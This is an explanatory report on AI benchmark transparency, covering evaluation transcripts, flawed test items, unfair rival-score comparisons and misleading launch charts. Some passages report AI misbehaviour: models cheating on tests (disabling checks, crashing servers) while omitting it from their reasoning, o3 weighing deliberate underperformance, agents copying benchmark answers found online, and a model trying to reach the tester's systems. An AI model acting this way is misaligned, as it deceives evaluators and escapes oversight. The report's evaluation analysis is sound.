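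### Faults in the test

Transcripts can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow a written policy. They ran 13 models and scored each on how often it would succeed at a task five times out of five.

A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those 25 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models therefore averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as one would expect if they were nearly impossible to pass.

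The researchers began with tasks that almost every model failed, so they may have been quicker to find fault with hard tasks than with easy ones. But a group at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were on the Princeton-led team's list. AI reviewers found most of the faulty tasks, but without human checks they would also have thrown out many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that people had judged faulty, along with 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, along with 9 others.

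The transcripts also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar scores. On 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know that. Using transcripts from the same family of tests, researchers at Princeton University found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. They support a proposal in NIST's draft guidance that testers release transcripts, and want release treated as a precondition for judging safety.

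### Copying by rivals

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold reasoning, because a rival could train its own model on it. There is good evidence that such training works. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. The s1 project, led by Stanford researchers, then did something similar with only 1,000 questions and the reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models produced for them.

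The 1,000 examples used in s1 are about as many as a benchmark release might contain. One transcript for each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems would be half that number. A benchmark's small size therefore doesn't rule out the risk, although the s1 team chose its questions carefully from a much larger pool and started with an already capable model.

The objection is much weaker for the rest of the transcript. A rival can already buy a model's answers, tool calls and reasoning summaries through the API in any quantity, even if the terms of service forbid training on them, so publishing a few hundred more would add little. Raw reasoning, however, isn't for sale. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymisation and restricted access to address worries about trade secrets, but only restricted access would help here, because removing names from the reasoning doesn't make it less useful for training.

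Publishing raw reasoning could also make it less informative. METR praises OpenAI for not training Sol on how its reasoning looks, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If the raw text were public, developers would have a stronger incentive to train models to make it presentable.

### Spoiling the test

A transcript of a successful attempt contains a worked solution, and even a transcript of a failed attempt usually contains the problem, so publishing either risks contaminating the benchmark.

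Models can also look up answers during a test. Besides the security walkthroughs that CAISI identified, Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's data on a public site, recognised it as a benchmark and copied the answers. Testers can prevent this by cutting off the internet. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, and in security tests it allows internet access only for installing software and visiting approved sites.

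Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't prevent developers from training it on published problems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), mentions canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help people detect whether a model has trained on a document. But developers can also generate new practice problems from published ones, so the paper concludes that a benchmark's owner has to withhold a large proportion of the problems to reduce the risk substantially.

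That is a strong reason to keep transcripts of hidden problems private, but a weak one for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and fixes come from public software projects. Publishing those transcripts would reveal the steps that lead to a fix, but the fixes have been online for years.

### Dangerous and private material

Transcripts of tests on weapons or computer attacks can contain the instructions that the tests were meant to keep from the public, and can show how a tester got past a model's safeguards. ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked such a test, perhaps with invented examples, and share the contents only with vetted recipients.

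Privacy is a smaller problem in most benchmarks (the customers in τ-Bench, for example, are fictional), but logs can reveal information about the tester. A configuration error made one of AISI's evaluations impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, triggering a security alert. A complete log of that run could help an attacker. Ordinary logs can also contain passwords and internal addresses.

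### Whether written reasoning is accurate

The remaining objection is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so publishing it could give readers false confidence. AISI's tests support this objection: models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for itself when to think at length. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

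This objection is a reason to publish the rest of the transcript, not just the reasoning. AISI's monitor could catch silent cheating because it read the models' actions as well as their reasoning. The kinds of cheating in CAISI's table, such as disabling a check or crashing a server, are all actions. A developer that removed the raw reasoning to protect it from rivals could still publish enough for outsiders to find most of this cheating.

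Publishing a model's answers and actions without its reasoning would lose some information. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. Its answer and actions alone would not have shown that it had considered underperforming.

### Partial disclosure

Developers that won't publish everything have several options, which protect against different risks:

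| Option | Protects against copying | Protects the test | Protects dangerous material | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Partly | Partly | No | How common the larger problems are |
| Redacted logs | If raw reasoning is removed | If problems and answers are removed | If done thoroughly | Whatever the remaining text shows |
| Encrypted logs | Until someone gets the key | Until someone gets the key | Until someone gets the key | Nothing, until the key is released |
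| Access for vetted testers | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only the testers' conclusions |
| Public problems only | No | Mostly | No | The score on public problems |

**Random samples.** A sample of 50 transcripts is enough to find a common problem. At the 4.8% rate that CAISI found on CVE-Bench, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 contains a success due to cheating. At Cybench's 0.3%, the chance is only 14%, and a reader would need about 1,000 transcripts to raise it to 95%. The developer must not choose the sample. It could publish its per-problem table and then use a later public lottery draw to select the rows. On a hidden benchmark, the owner would have to replace each problem that the sample exposed.

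Redacting logs works well for passwords and names. It is much less useful when it removes the problem itself, because reviewers can't tell whether a model broke rules they can't see. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers needed the airline's policy and the answer key to find the faulty tasks in τ-Bench. The developer also chooses what to redact, and could remove embarrassing passages along with sensitive ones.

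**Encrypted logs.** A developer could publish an encrypted copy of its transcripts on launch day and hand over the key later. It could not then change the record unnoticed, but it could still leave out runs before encrypting the file, so an outside body would have to attest that the record was complete. A leaked key would expose all the transcripts at once. Some owners may prefer to print the password beside the file, which keeps the text from simple web crawlers but not from an agent that can read the page and run code.

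METR's work on Sol shows what vetted testers can achieve. METR saw the raw reasoning, found the cheating and published three estimates where a launch chart would have had one. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Access also depends on the developer's goodwill, as AISI's incomplete access to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows.

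**Publishing transcripts of public problems only** is the easiest option to adopt, and it has the best record so far, since both the replay study and the check of the SWE-bench loophole relied on such transcripts. ARC Prize had set a precedent when it released o3's attempts in December 2024. But the score in a launch chart often comes from hidden problems. Replays of ARC-AGI-3's public games, for example, can't explain why Sol scored lower on the semi-private ones.

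## Comparisons with competitors' models

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has two columns for its own models, three for Anthropic's Claude models and one for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if OpenAI published every outcome and transcript behind the first two columns, readers would still have to trust it about the other four. Those four determine whether Astra looks like the best model available or one of several good ones.

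### Where a rival's score comes from

A developer can copy a rival's score from the rival's report, copy it from a public leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. OpenAI appears to have done all three for Astra.

| Source of the score | Example in Astra's table | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's own report | Claude Fable 5.1 on BenchCAD, 84.3% | Towards the rival, which chose its own conditions |
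| A public leaderboard | Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, 70.2% | Towards models that suit the leaderboard's settings; the score may be old |
| The developer's own run | Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, 58.1% | Against the rival, whose model the tester knows less well |

A company's own figure for its model is usually close to the best its engineers could get, so a competitor that quotes it is being generous, but the test conditions may differ. OpenAI accepted Claude's scores on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, even though they reflect three modifications to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. If the modifications raised Claude's scores, Astra's true lead over Fable 5.1 is larger than 11.6 points. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, OpenAI ignored the tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. Both choices may be right, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it accepted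 one set of changes and rejected the other.

A leaderboard's operator has no stake in either company and usually tests every model the same way, but the scores go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's table, Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice in about a week. Because of changes to the tests rather than the models, Fable 5.1's lead first fell to 57 against 55, and then the two models tied at 53. OpenAI printed the index's version number, which lets a reader work out what happened.

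Leaderboard settings can also differ from the developer's. The table lists Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, obtained with the Standard harness, beside Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the Provider Adapter. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% has the same mismatch.

A developer that runs a competitor's model itself can match the test conditions, but it may get weaker results from that model than the model is capable of. This can happen without bad faith, because the developer's engineers have spent months learning which prompts and settings suit their own model and have little reason to do the same for a competitor's. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Google's Gemini Pro on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They got 64.1%, while Google had reported 71.8% with the same style of prompt, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind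 free ChatGPT, says study*. Google's safety filters had blocked some answers, which the researchers counted as wrong, and that may explain part of the gap.

Refusals cause trouble in Astra's table too, because OpenAI handled them in three ways:

- On three biology and chemistry tests, it left out Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions.
- On HealthBench Professional, it had Opus 5 answer where Fable 5.1 refused, so the 58.1% belongs to a mixture of two models.
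- On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, it used scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

Each method is defensible for its own test, but the same column heading covers three different things. OpenAI's footnote doesn't explain why Opus 5's cells are also blank on the biology and chemistry tests.

OpenAI also gave its own models some advantages. It lifted ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, which it says made little difference because the models are fast. On FrontierCode, a coding test, it gave Astra an extra prompt to write clean, mergeable code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't optimise this prompt for the test and that Codex includes a similar one. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so even a small effect from the prompt would change how the two compare.

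### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in 2023

Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 is the standard example of an unequal comparison. Google claimed that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, and published a chart that put it ahead of GPT-4 in almost every category. Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* reproduced the chart. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compared Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU with a previous best of 86.4%, GPT-4's score.

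The two models had answered under different prompting. For GPT-4's 86.4%, OpenAI had used the usual method, known as 5-shot, in which the prompt contains five example questions with answers. For Gemini's 90.04%, Google had the model write 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the model gave that answer, and otherwise it answered directly without reasoning. Google's report has both models' scores under both methods:

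| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported by OpenAI) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% (run by Google) | Gemini Ultra by 2.8 points |

Gemini's headline lead of 3.6 points over GPT-4 came from comparing Gemini's better score with GPT-4's worse one. Google also published the other two scores but, as The Decoder pointed out at the time, displayed them less prominently.

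Google also compared an unreleased model with a competitor's older one. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, noted in *Google's Multimodal Challenger* that Gemini Ultra was not yet available, while OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo, which was better than GPT-4.

About a week later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that GPT-4 could score 90.10% on MMLU with a more elaborate prompting method, The Decoder reported. That was 3.7 points above OpenAI's own figure, enough to erase Google's headline lead, and 2.8 points above the score Google had got from GPT-4. Microsoft's comparison was no fairer than Google's, since it used a new prompting method for GPT-4 and Google's older one for Gemini. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 points amounts to about eight questions out of roughly 14,000.

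### How Astra's table changed after launch

OpenAI first published its Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. The company blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared internet archive snapshots of the page for Fortune and found that several scores had changed. The table below adds the figures from a later copy of OpenAI's post.

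| Result | First version | Later figures, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, 83%, 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, 83% |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5%, 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% |
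| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% |

The FrontierMath edits mattered most for the comparison with Anthropic. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20, then to 15, and eventually back to 10. The scores fit a set of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have solved 36, then 32 (78%), then 34. With so few problems, a second run could easily move a score by about four points. A drop of ten would be unusual but possible. OpenAI gives no source for the Claude scores in this row, so outsiders can't tell whether the 78% came from a new run, a different setting or a mistake.

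The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes false claims, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal test. Astra's rate was originally about a third of Sol's. After the edit it was about a fifth, although the gap had shrunk from 8 points to 7.4. Both rates had returned to their original values by the evening of 4 September, when Fortune published its article.

Other edits hurt Astra's standing. The higher ExploitBench score for Sol narrowed Astra's lead, and OpenAI's explanations of it are hard to reconcile. OpenAI told Fortune that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a later footnote, it said the 5.5% resulted from a 300-turn limit that customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. The first explanation implies that 5.5% is the better guide to the product, but the second implies that it is too low.

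The HealthBench edits raised two of Anthropic's scores, and OpenAI gives no reason for the increases. Forlini writes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests. But OpenAI states in a footnote that it evaluated all the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

OpenAI told Fortune that scores usually vary by a few points between runs and that it had made the fixes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which makes late corrections likely.

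Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also found that Astra's system card gives hardly any details about how the hallucination rate was measured, not even the number of test items.

The snapshots are weak evidence of benchmaxxing. A company re-running tests to make its model look better would normally keep the favorable results, but OpenAI reversed the largest of them and also made changes that helped Anthropic. The timing looks worse for OpenAI, since the page showed the 78% and the 2% that afternoon, when most readers could first load it. The criticism of the system card holds either way, because readers can't judge a change from 4.2% to 2% without knowing how many items it involves.

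Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model snapshot, the harness and the grading often still change in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. One dated sentence per change would have answered most of the questions about Astra's table, and would also help readers of translations. The Dutch version of OpenAI's post still lists Gemini 3.7 Flash in its academic table, where the English version lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, and gives Opus 5 a score of 93.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond instead of 93.7%.

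### A comparison on nearly equal terms

The same launch post contains a much fairer comparison. It reports how often each model caused a bad outcome on OpenAI's internal benchmark of computer-use tasks, which OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI ran its own models and Claude in a generic harness based on the standard computer-use tools that each company offers developers, and switched off the extra protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally get. The rates were 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol.

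On equal terms, with the protections switched off, Sol caused bad outcomes more than twice as often as Fable 5.1. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, Sol's rate was 4.3%, and a table showing that figure beside Fable 5.1's 9.5% would have made Sol look more than twice as safe.

The comparison still has limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. Providers' safeguards and tools differ, and no customer uses Codex in the configuration that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also wrote the benchmark and chose the tasks. If it picked tasks on which its older models had misbehaved, that choice would make Sol look worse and might make every later model look better.

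### Whether developers should publish comparisons

A score is hard to interpret without other models' scores. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is more impressive than it seems alone, because Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Sol 18.1%. A comparison can also make a score less impressive. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, but every model in the table scored at least 92.6%, so the test hardly separates them any more.

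The argument against developers publishing these comparisons is that they are poor judges of their rivals. They elicit rivals' models less well than their own, and they choose which rivals and tests appear. They may be tempted to leave out those where a rival wins, as OpenAI and ARC Prize left the strongest outside systems off the o3 graphs. OpenAI's table for Astra has a suspicious blank for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which TNW says Fable 5.1 leads with 70, three points above Astra. The table also has no column for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which beat Astra on the Intelligence Index.

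Fable 5.1 was new, so OpenAI may simply have had no score to put in the blank cell. The omission also gained OpenAI little, because Opus 5 (68.1) and Fable 5 (67.2) already beat Astra (67.0) in that row. OpenAI left other defeats in the table, including one on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

If developers stopped publishing comparisons, readers would make their own by copying numbers from several launch posts, and would know even less about the test conditions. It is better for developers to publish comparisons and label the source of each rival's score. Readers can then judge which model the comparison probably favors, giving less weight to a narrow lead when the developer tested the rival's model itself and more to a lead over the rival's best self-reported score.

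### What providers' terms allow

A contract could also prevent a developer from publishing a comparison, though the main providers' terms don't seem to forbid this. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. None of its 15 categories of restriction concerns benchmarking, but it warns that companies may find it hard to comply with the terms when they use a rival's model as a benchmark.

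Providers often ban customers from using a model to build a competing one, which makes comparisons difficult. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had also been comparing Claude with its own models. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. But OpenAI also used such results to adjust its own models, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. A company that uses test results from a competitor's model to improve its own comes close to breaking the competitor's terms, and the competitor decides whether it has.

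Some smaller providers are stricter. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* that Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, bans customers from publishing benchmark results. The site also lists a ban on competitive benchmarking at Fireworks AI, which hosts other developers' models. Database vendors have long used such bans, called DeWitt clauses after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s.

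AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes a more useful approach. It lets customers benchmark its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to replicate the test. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's terms prohibit it. ConductAtlas lists this clause among the terms for Bedrock, the AWS service through which OpenAI also sells Astra. A rival that tested Astra there would therefore have to disclose more about its run than OpenAI discloses about most of the Claude scores in its own table.

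### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison needs the same problems, the same version of the test and the same rule for counting attempts. It should use the competitor's best model available at the time, with safeguards either on or off for both models. If one model gets extra time or an extra instruction, the other should get it too, or the developer should report scores with and without it.

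Equal elicitation is harder, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Google gave GPT-4 the same 32-chain method as Gemini Ultra, and Microsoft still got a higher score from GPT-4 with a different method. The developer can run each model both in a shared minimal setup and with the settings its maker recommends, much as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. It can also send a competitor the setup used to test that competitor's model a few days before launch, and publish any objection. That would be awkward for a secret launch, but the developer could send only the results for the competitor's own model.

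The developer should decide which competitors' models and benchmarks to include before it sees the scores, and explain every blank cell in the comparison table. It should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Most of this information fits in a footnote. For Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, the footnote would state that the 58.1% comes from OpenAI's own run, that GPT-5.4 graded the answers and adjusted for length, and that Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5.1 refused. It would also give the number of refused questions and explain why the score was 56.6% in an earlier version. OpenAI's post already includes all of this except the last two items.

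## How graphs can exaggerate an improvement

A developer can test every model on equal terms and still publish a misleading chart of the results. Some charts print the right scores above bars of the wrong length, and the best-known example is from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Others have accurate bars but leave out a result that would make the new model look ordinary, most famously at xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025.

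### Cut axes and the lie factor

In a bar chart, a bar for 80% should be twice as long as one for 40%, but it won't be if the axis starts above zero. The statistician Edward Tufte measures this distortion with the lie factor, which datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* defines as the size of the effect shown in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. A chart drawn in proportion has a lie factor of 1.

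Suppose an old model scores 70%, a new one scores 75%, and the developer starts the graph's axis at 65%. The bars are then 5 and 10 units tall, so the new model's bar is 100% taller, although its score is only 7.1% higher (5/70). Tufte's lie factor, the increase shown in the graph divided by the increase in the data, is therefore 14. In Tufte's example, a newspaper graphic of US fuel-economy standards showed a 53% increase as a 783% increase, a lie factor of about 15.

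For two bars, the lie factor works out to the old score divided by its distance from the start of the axis, here 70/(70 − 65). The new score cancels out, so a given cut exaggerates a one-point gain and a 20-point gain by the same multiple. The position of the cut matters a great deal:

| Axis starts at | Gain the bars show | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 7 |
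| 65% | 100% | 14 |
| 69% | 500% | 70 |

OnlineStatBook's *Lie Factor* treats a graph as generally unacceptable if its lie factor is below 0.95 or above 1.05. Under that rule, if the old score is 70%, the axis can start no higher than about 3%.

The lie factor also depends on how one measures an effect. *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a letter by Lebedev on Tufte's website, argues for comparing multiples instead of dividing one percentage gain by another. In the example above, the new bar is 2 times as tall as the old one and the new score is 1.07 times the old one, so this method gives a lie factor of 1.9 instead of 14. Another reader sided with Tufte. Both methods give 1 for an honest chart, but a lie factor quoted without its formula is hard to interpret.

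### How readers judge cut axes

In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) showed online participants bar charts and line charts whose y-axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. Participants rated on a five-point scale how different the first and last values were, or how quickly the values were changing. Starting the axis above 0 made differences seem larger in both kinds of chart. The exaggeration persisted in designs that warn the reader, such as bars with a visible break.

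Quantitative training offers only limited protection against being misled by bar graphs with cut axes. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant, but only when nobody had warned the participants about cut axes.

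Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, measured whether people could read a bar chart correctly when its axis was cut. They showed 122 participants charts of a company's monthly profits over two years and gave each participant one of four tasks for 40 trials. A computer chose at random where to cut the axis, and some of the cuts made the smaller of two growth rates look larger.

Benchmark scores could produce the same reversal. Suppose one company's model improves from 60% to 80%, a rise of a third, and another's from 30% to 38%, a rise of about a quarter. On an axis that starts at 25%, the first company's new bar is 1.6 times as tall as its old one, while the second company's is 2.6 times as tall, so the company that improved less seems to have improved more. With these scores, this happens whenever the axis starts above 10%.

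The table compares Long and Kay's order-reversing cuts with charts that started at zero:

| Task | Effect of the cut | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two gaps is larger | 0.3 points more answers correct | 1.9 fewer to 2.4 more |
| Estimate the size of a gap (units from 1 to 100) | Error larger by 0.6 units | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Say which of two percentage changes is larger | 12.5 points fewer answers correct | 5.5 to 19.5 fewer |
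| Estimate the ratio of two bars | Error larger by 1.0 percentage point | 0.0 to 2.2 |

Cuts that kept the order of the growth rates did not detectably harm people's ability to compare them. So a careful reader can usually get the size of a gap from a cut chart, and the serious risk is misjudging relative growth. But someone watching a launch video has a few seconds and is probably forming an impression rather than working out a difference, so the rating experiments are a better guide to how that person will read the chart.

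### When a cut axis is reasonable

An axis that starts at zero can mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a magazine's chart of global temperature with an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes a century of warming look almost level. For a series over time, Tufte recommends a baseline that shows the data rather than one at zero. Alberto Cairo, who also writes about charts, asks for a zero baseline where height or length represents the number, but he thinks a line chart can start closer to the data because it uses position and angle.

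Zero isn't always the natural starting point for a benchmark either. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses scores 25%, so a score of 50% is a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A developer could fairly start the axis at 25% and label it "chance". For scores of 70% and 75%, that graph would have a lie factor of about 1.6 and fail OnlineStatBook's rule.

The sensible compromise for close scores is to plot them as dots on an axis that doesn't start at zero, print the numbers beside them and mark where the axis starts. The experiments suggest that this will still exaggerate the difference for some readers, because the effect persisted when lines replaced bars. A developer should therefore choose a range in which differences look large only if they matter, as Correll and colleagues advise.

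### One point or half the errors

If a model's accuracy improves from 98% to 99%, a bar chart of accuracy that starts at zero shows two bars of almost equal height. A bar chart of error rates that also starts at zero shows the new bar at half the height of the old one, because the error rate fell from 2% to 1%. Both charts draw the change in proportion to the numbers (a lie factor of 1), so a developer can choose either impression without distorting the data.

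Describing the gain as one percentage point is fairer when the benefit grows with the number of correct answers. For example, a quiz site that switches to the new model gets one more right answer per hundred questions, which is a small improvement.

The error version is fairer when the expense comes from failures. If an employee has to find and repair each mistake, the new model halves that work. The error version is also fairer for long tasks that any single mistake would spoil. If a task has 50 steps and each step succeeds independently, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes the task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 61% of the time.

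An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the error rate, but its significance depends on the size of the benchmark. On 100 problems, it means one wrong answer instead of two, which could easily be luck. On 10,000 problems, it means 100 wrong answers instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the problems, a model that scores 99% may already be solving every problem correctly.

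OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports one improvement as two rates and another as a relative reduction. It gives the rate of deception in a large set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations as 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5, so a reader can work out both the 2.7-point drop and the 56% cut. It also says that GPT-5's responses, when the model is thinking, are about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, but that sentence doesn't include the error rates. An 80% cut could take errors from 20% to 4% or from 1% to 0.2%, and a customer would care much more about the first. Giving both rates, as OpenAI did for deception, avoids the problem.

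### The GPT-5 bars

OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream included a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. Another GPT-5 score, 52.8%, had a taller bar than o3's 69.1%.

The mistake greatly exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3. If GPT-5's bar was drawn in proportion to GPT-4o's, it was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's, a gain of 143%. GPT-5's actual score was 8.4% higher than o3's, so the lie factor was about 17, higher than in the example with the axis cut at 65%.

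A second chart had a different fault, a wrong label. It gave GPT-5's rate of deception on coding tasks as 50.0% and o3's as 47.4%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that o3's bar was nevertheless roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's, and that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. The bars had been about right, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5. The error made GPT-5 look worse to anyone who read the number.

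Sam Altman called the errors in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts a "mega chart screwup" in a post on X. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, he later said on Reddit that the scores in the first chart were accurate but the bars were wrong, and that the numbers on another slide were wrong. He blamed human error by tired staff working late. OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post, but Futurism's *Off the Charts* notes that the originals were still in the livestream video.

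Altman's explanation is plausible. The errors were too obvious to fool anyone who looked at the labels for long, and one of them made OpenAI look worse. The corrected figure contradicts Tech.co's claim that the charts made GPT-5 seem better at avoiding deception than it was. Charting software normally sets a bar's height from its number, so mistakes like these suggest that someone adjusted the slides by hand. A developer can prevent them by drawing each chart directly from the results file.

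### Grok 3 and the missing score

xAI's Grok 3 chart involved a less obvious problem, because every bar could be the right height and the comparison would still be unfair. The benchmark was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US high-school students with 30 problems across its two papers. xAI gave each Grok model 64 attempts at every problem and took the most common answer, a method called "cons@64", short for consensus. OpenAI's o3-mini had only a single-attempt score in the chart.

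Majority voting helps a model that is often right but inconsistent. Suppose a model gets the correct answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 20%, and spreads the rest across many other wrong answers. The most common answer out of 64 attempts is then correct about 98% of the time. The method is legitimate because picking the most common answer doesn't require the answer key, but it uses 64 times as much computing as a single attempt.

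Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores under both methods:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 led o3-mini by 6.7 points on the tallest bars but trailed it by 9.3 points on single attempts, a 16-point difference between the two comparisons.

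These figures aren't enough to calculate the empty cell exactly. Voting removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors and 70% of Grok 3's. If it had removed a similar share of o3-mini's errors, o3-mini would have scored between about 93% and 96%, level with Grok 3 or slightly ahead. The test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so neither company had strong evidence of a lead.

The argument took place on X on 20 February 2025, and LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the posts. Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and claimed that o3-mini was better "in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called this "completely wrong" and said that xAI had used the same method as OpenAI.

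Babuschkin had a point about the drawing style. OpenAI's launch post for o3-mini, published a few weeks earlier, also has bars with a shaded region for the majority vote of 64 samples. Interconnects had complained in December that readers often missed what the shading in OpenAI's charts meant. But Data Phoenix notes that OpenAI used the style to show that its new o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 with 64. In xAI's chart, the extra attempts instead favoured the model it was launching.

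Power's claim was also too strong. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on three other tests: AIME 2024, GPQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. xAI could fairly have argued that its model was good without using the voting results.

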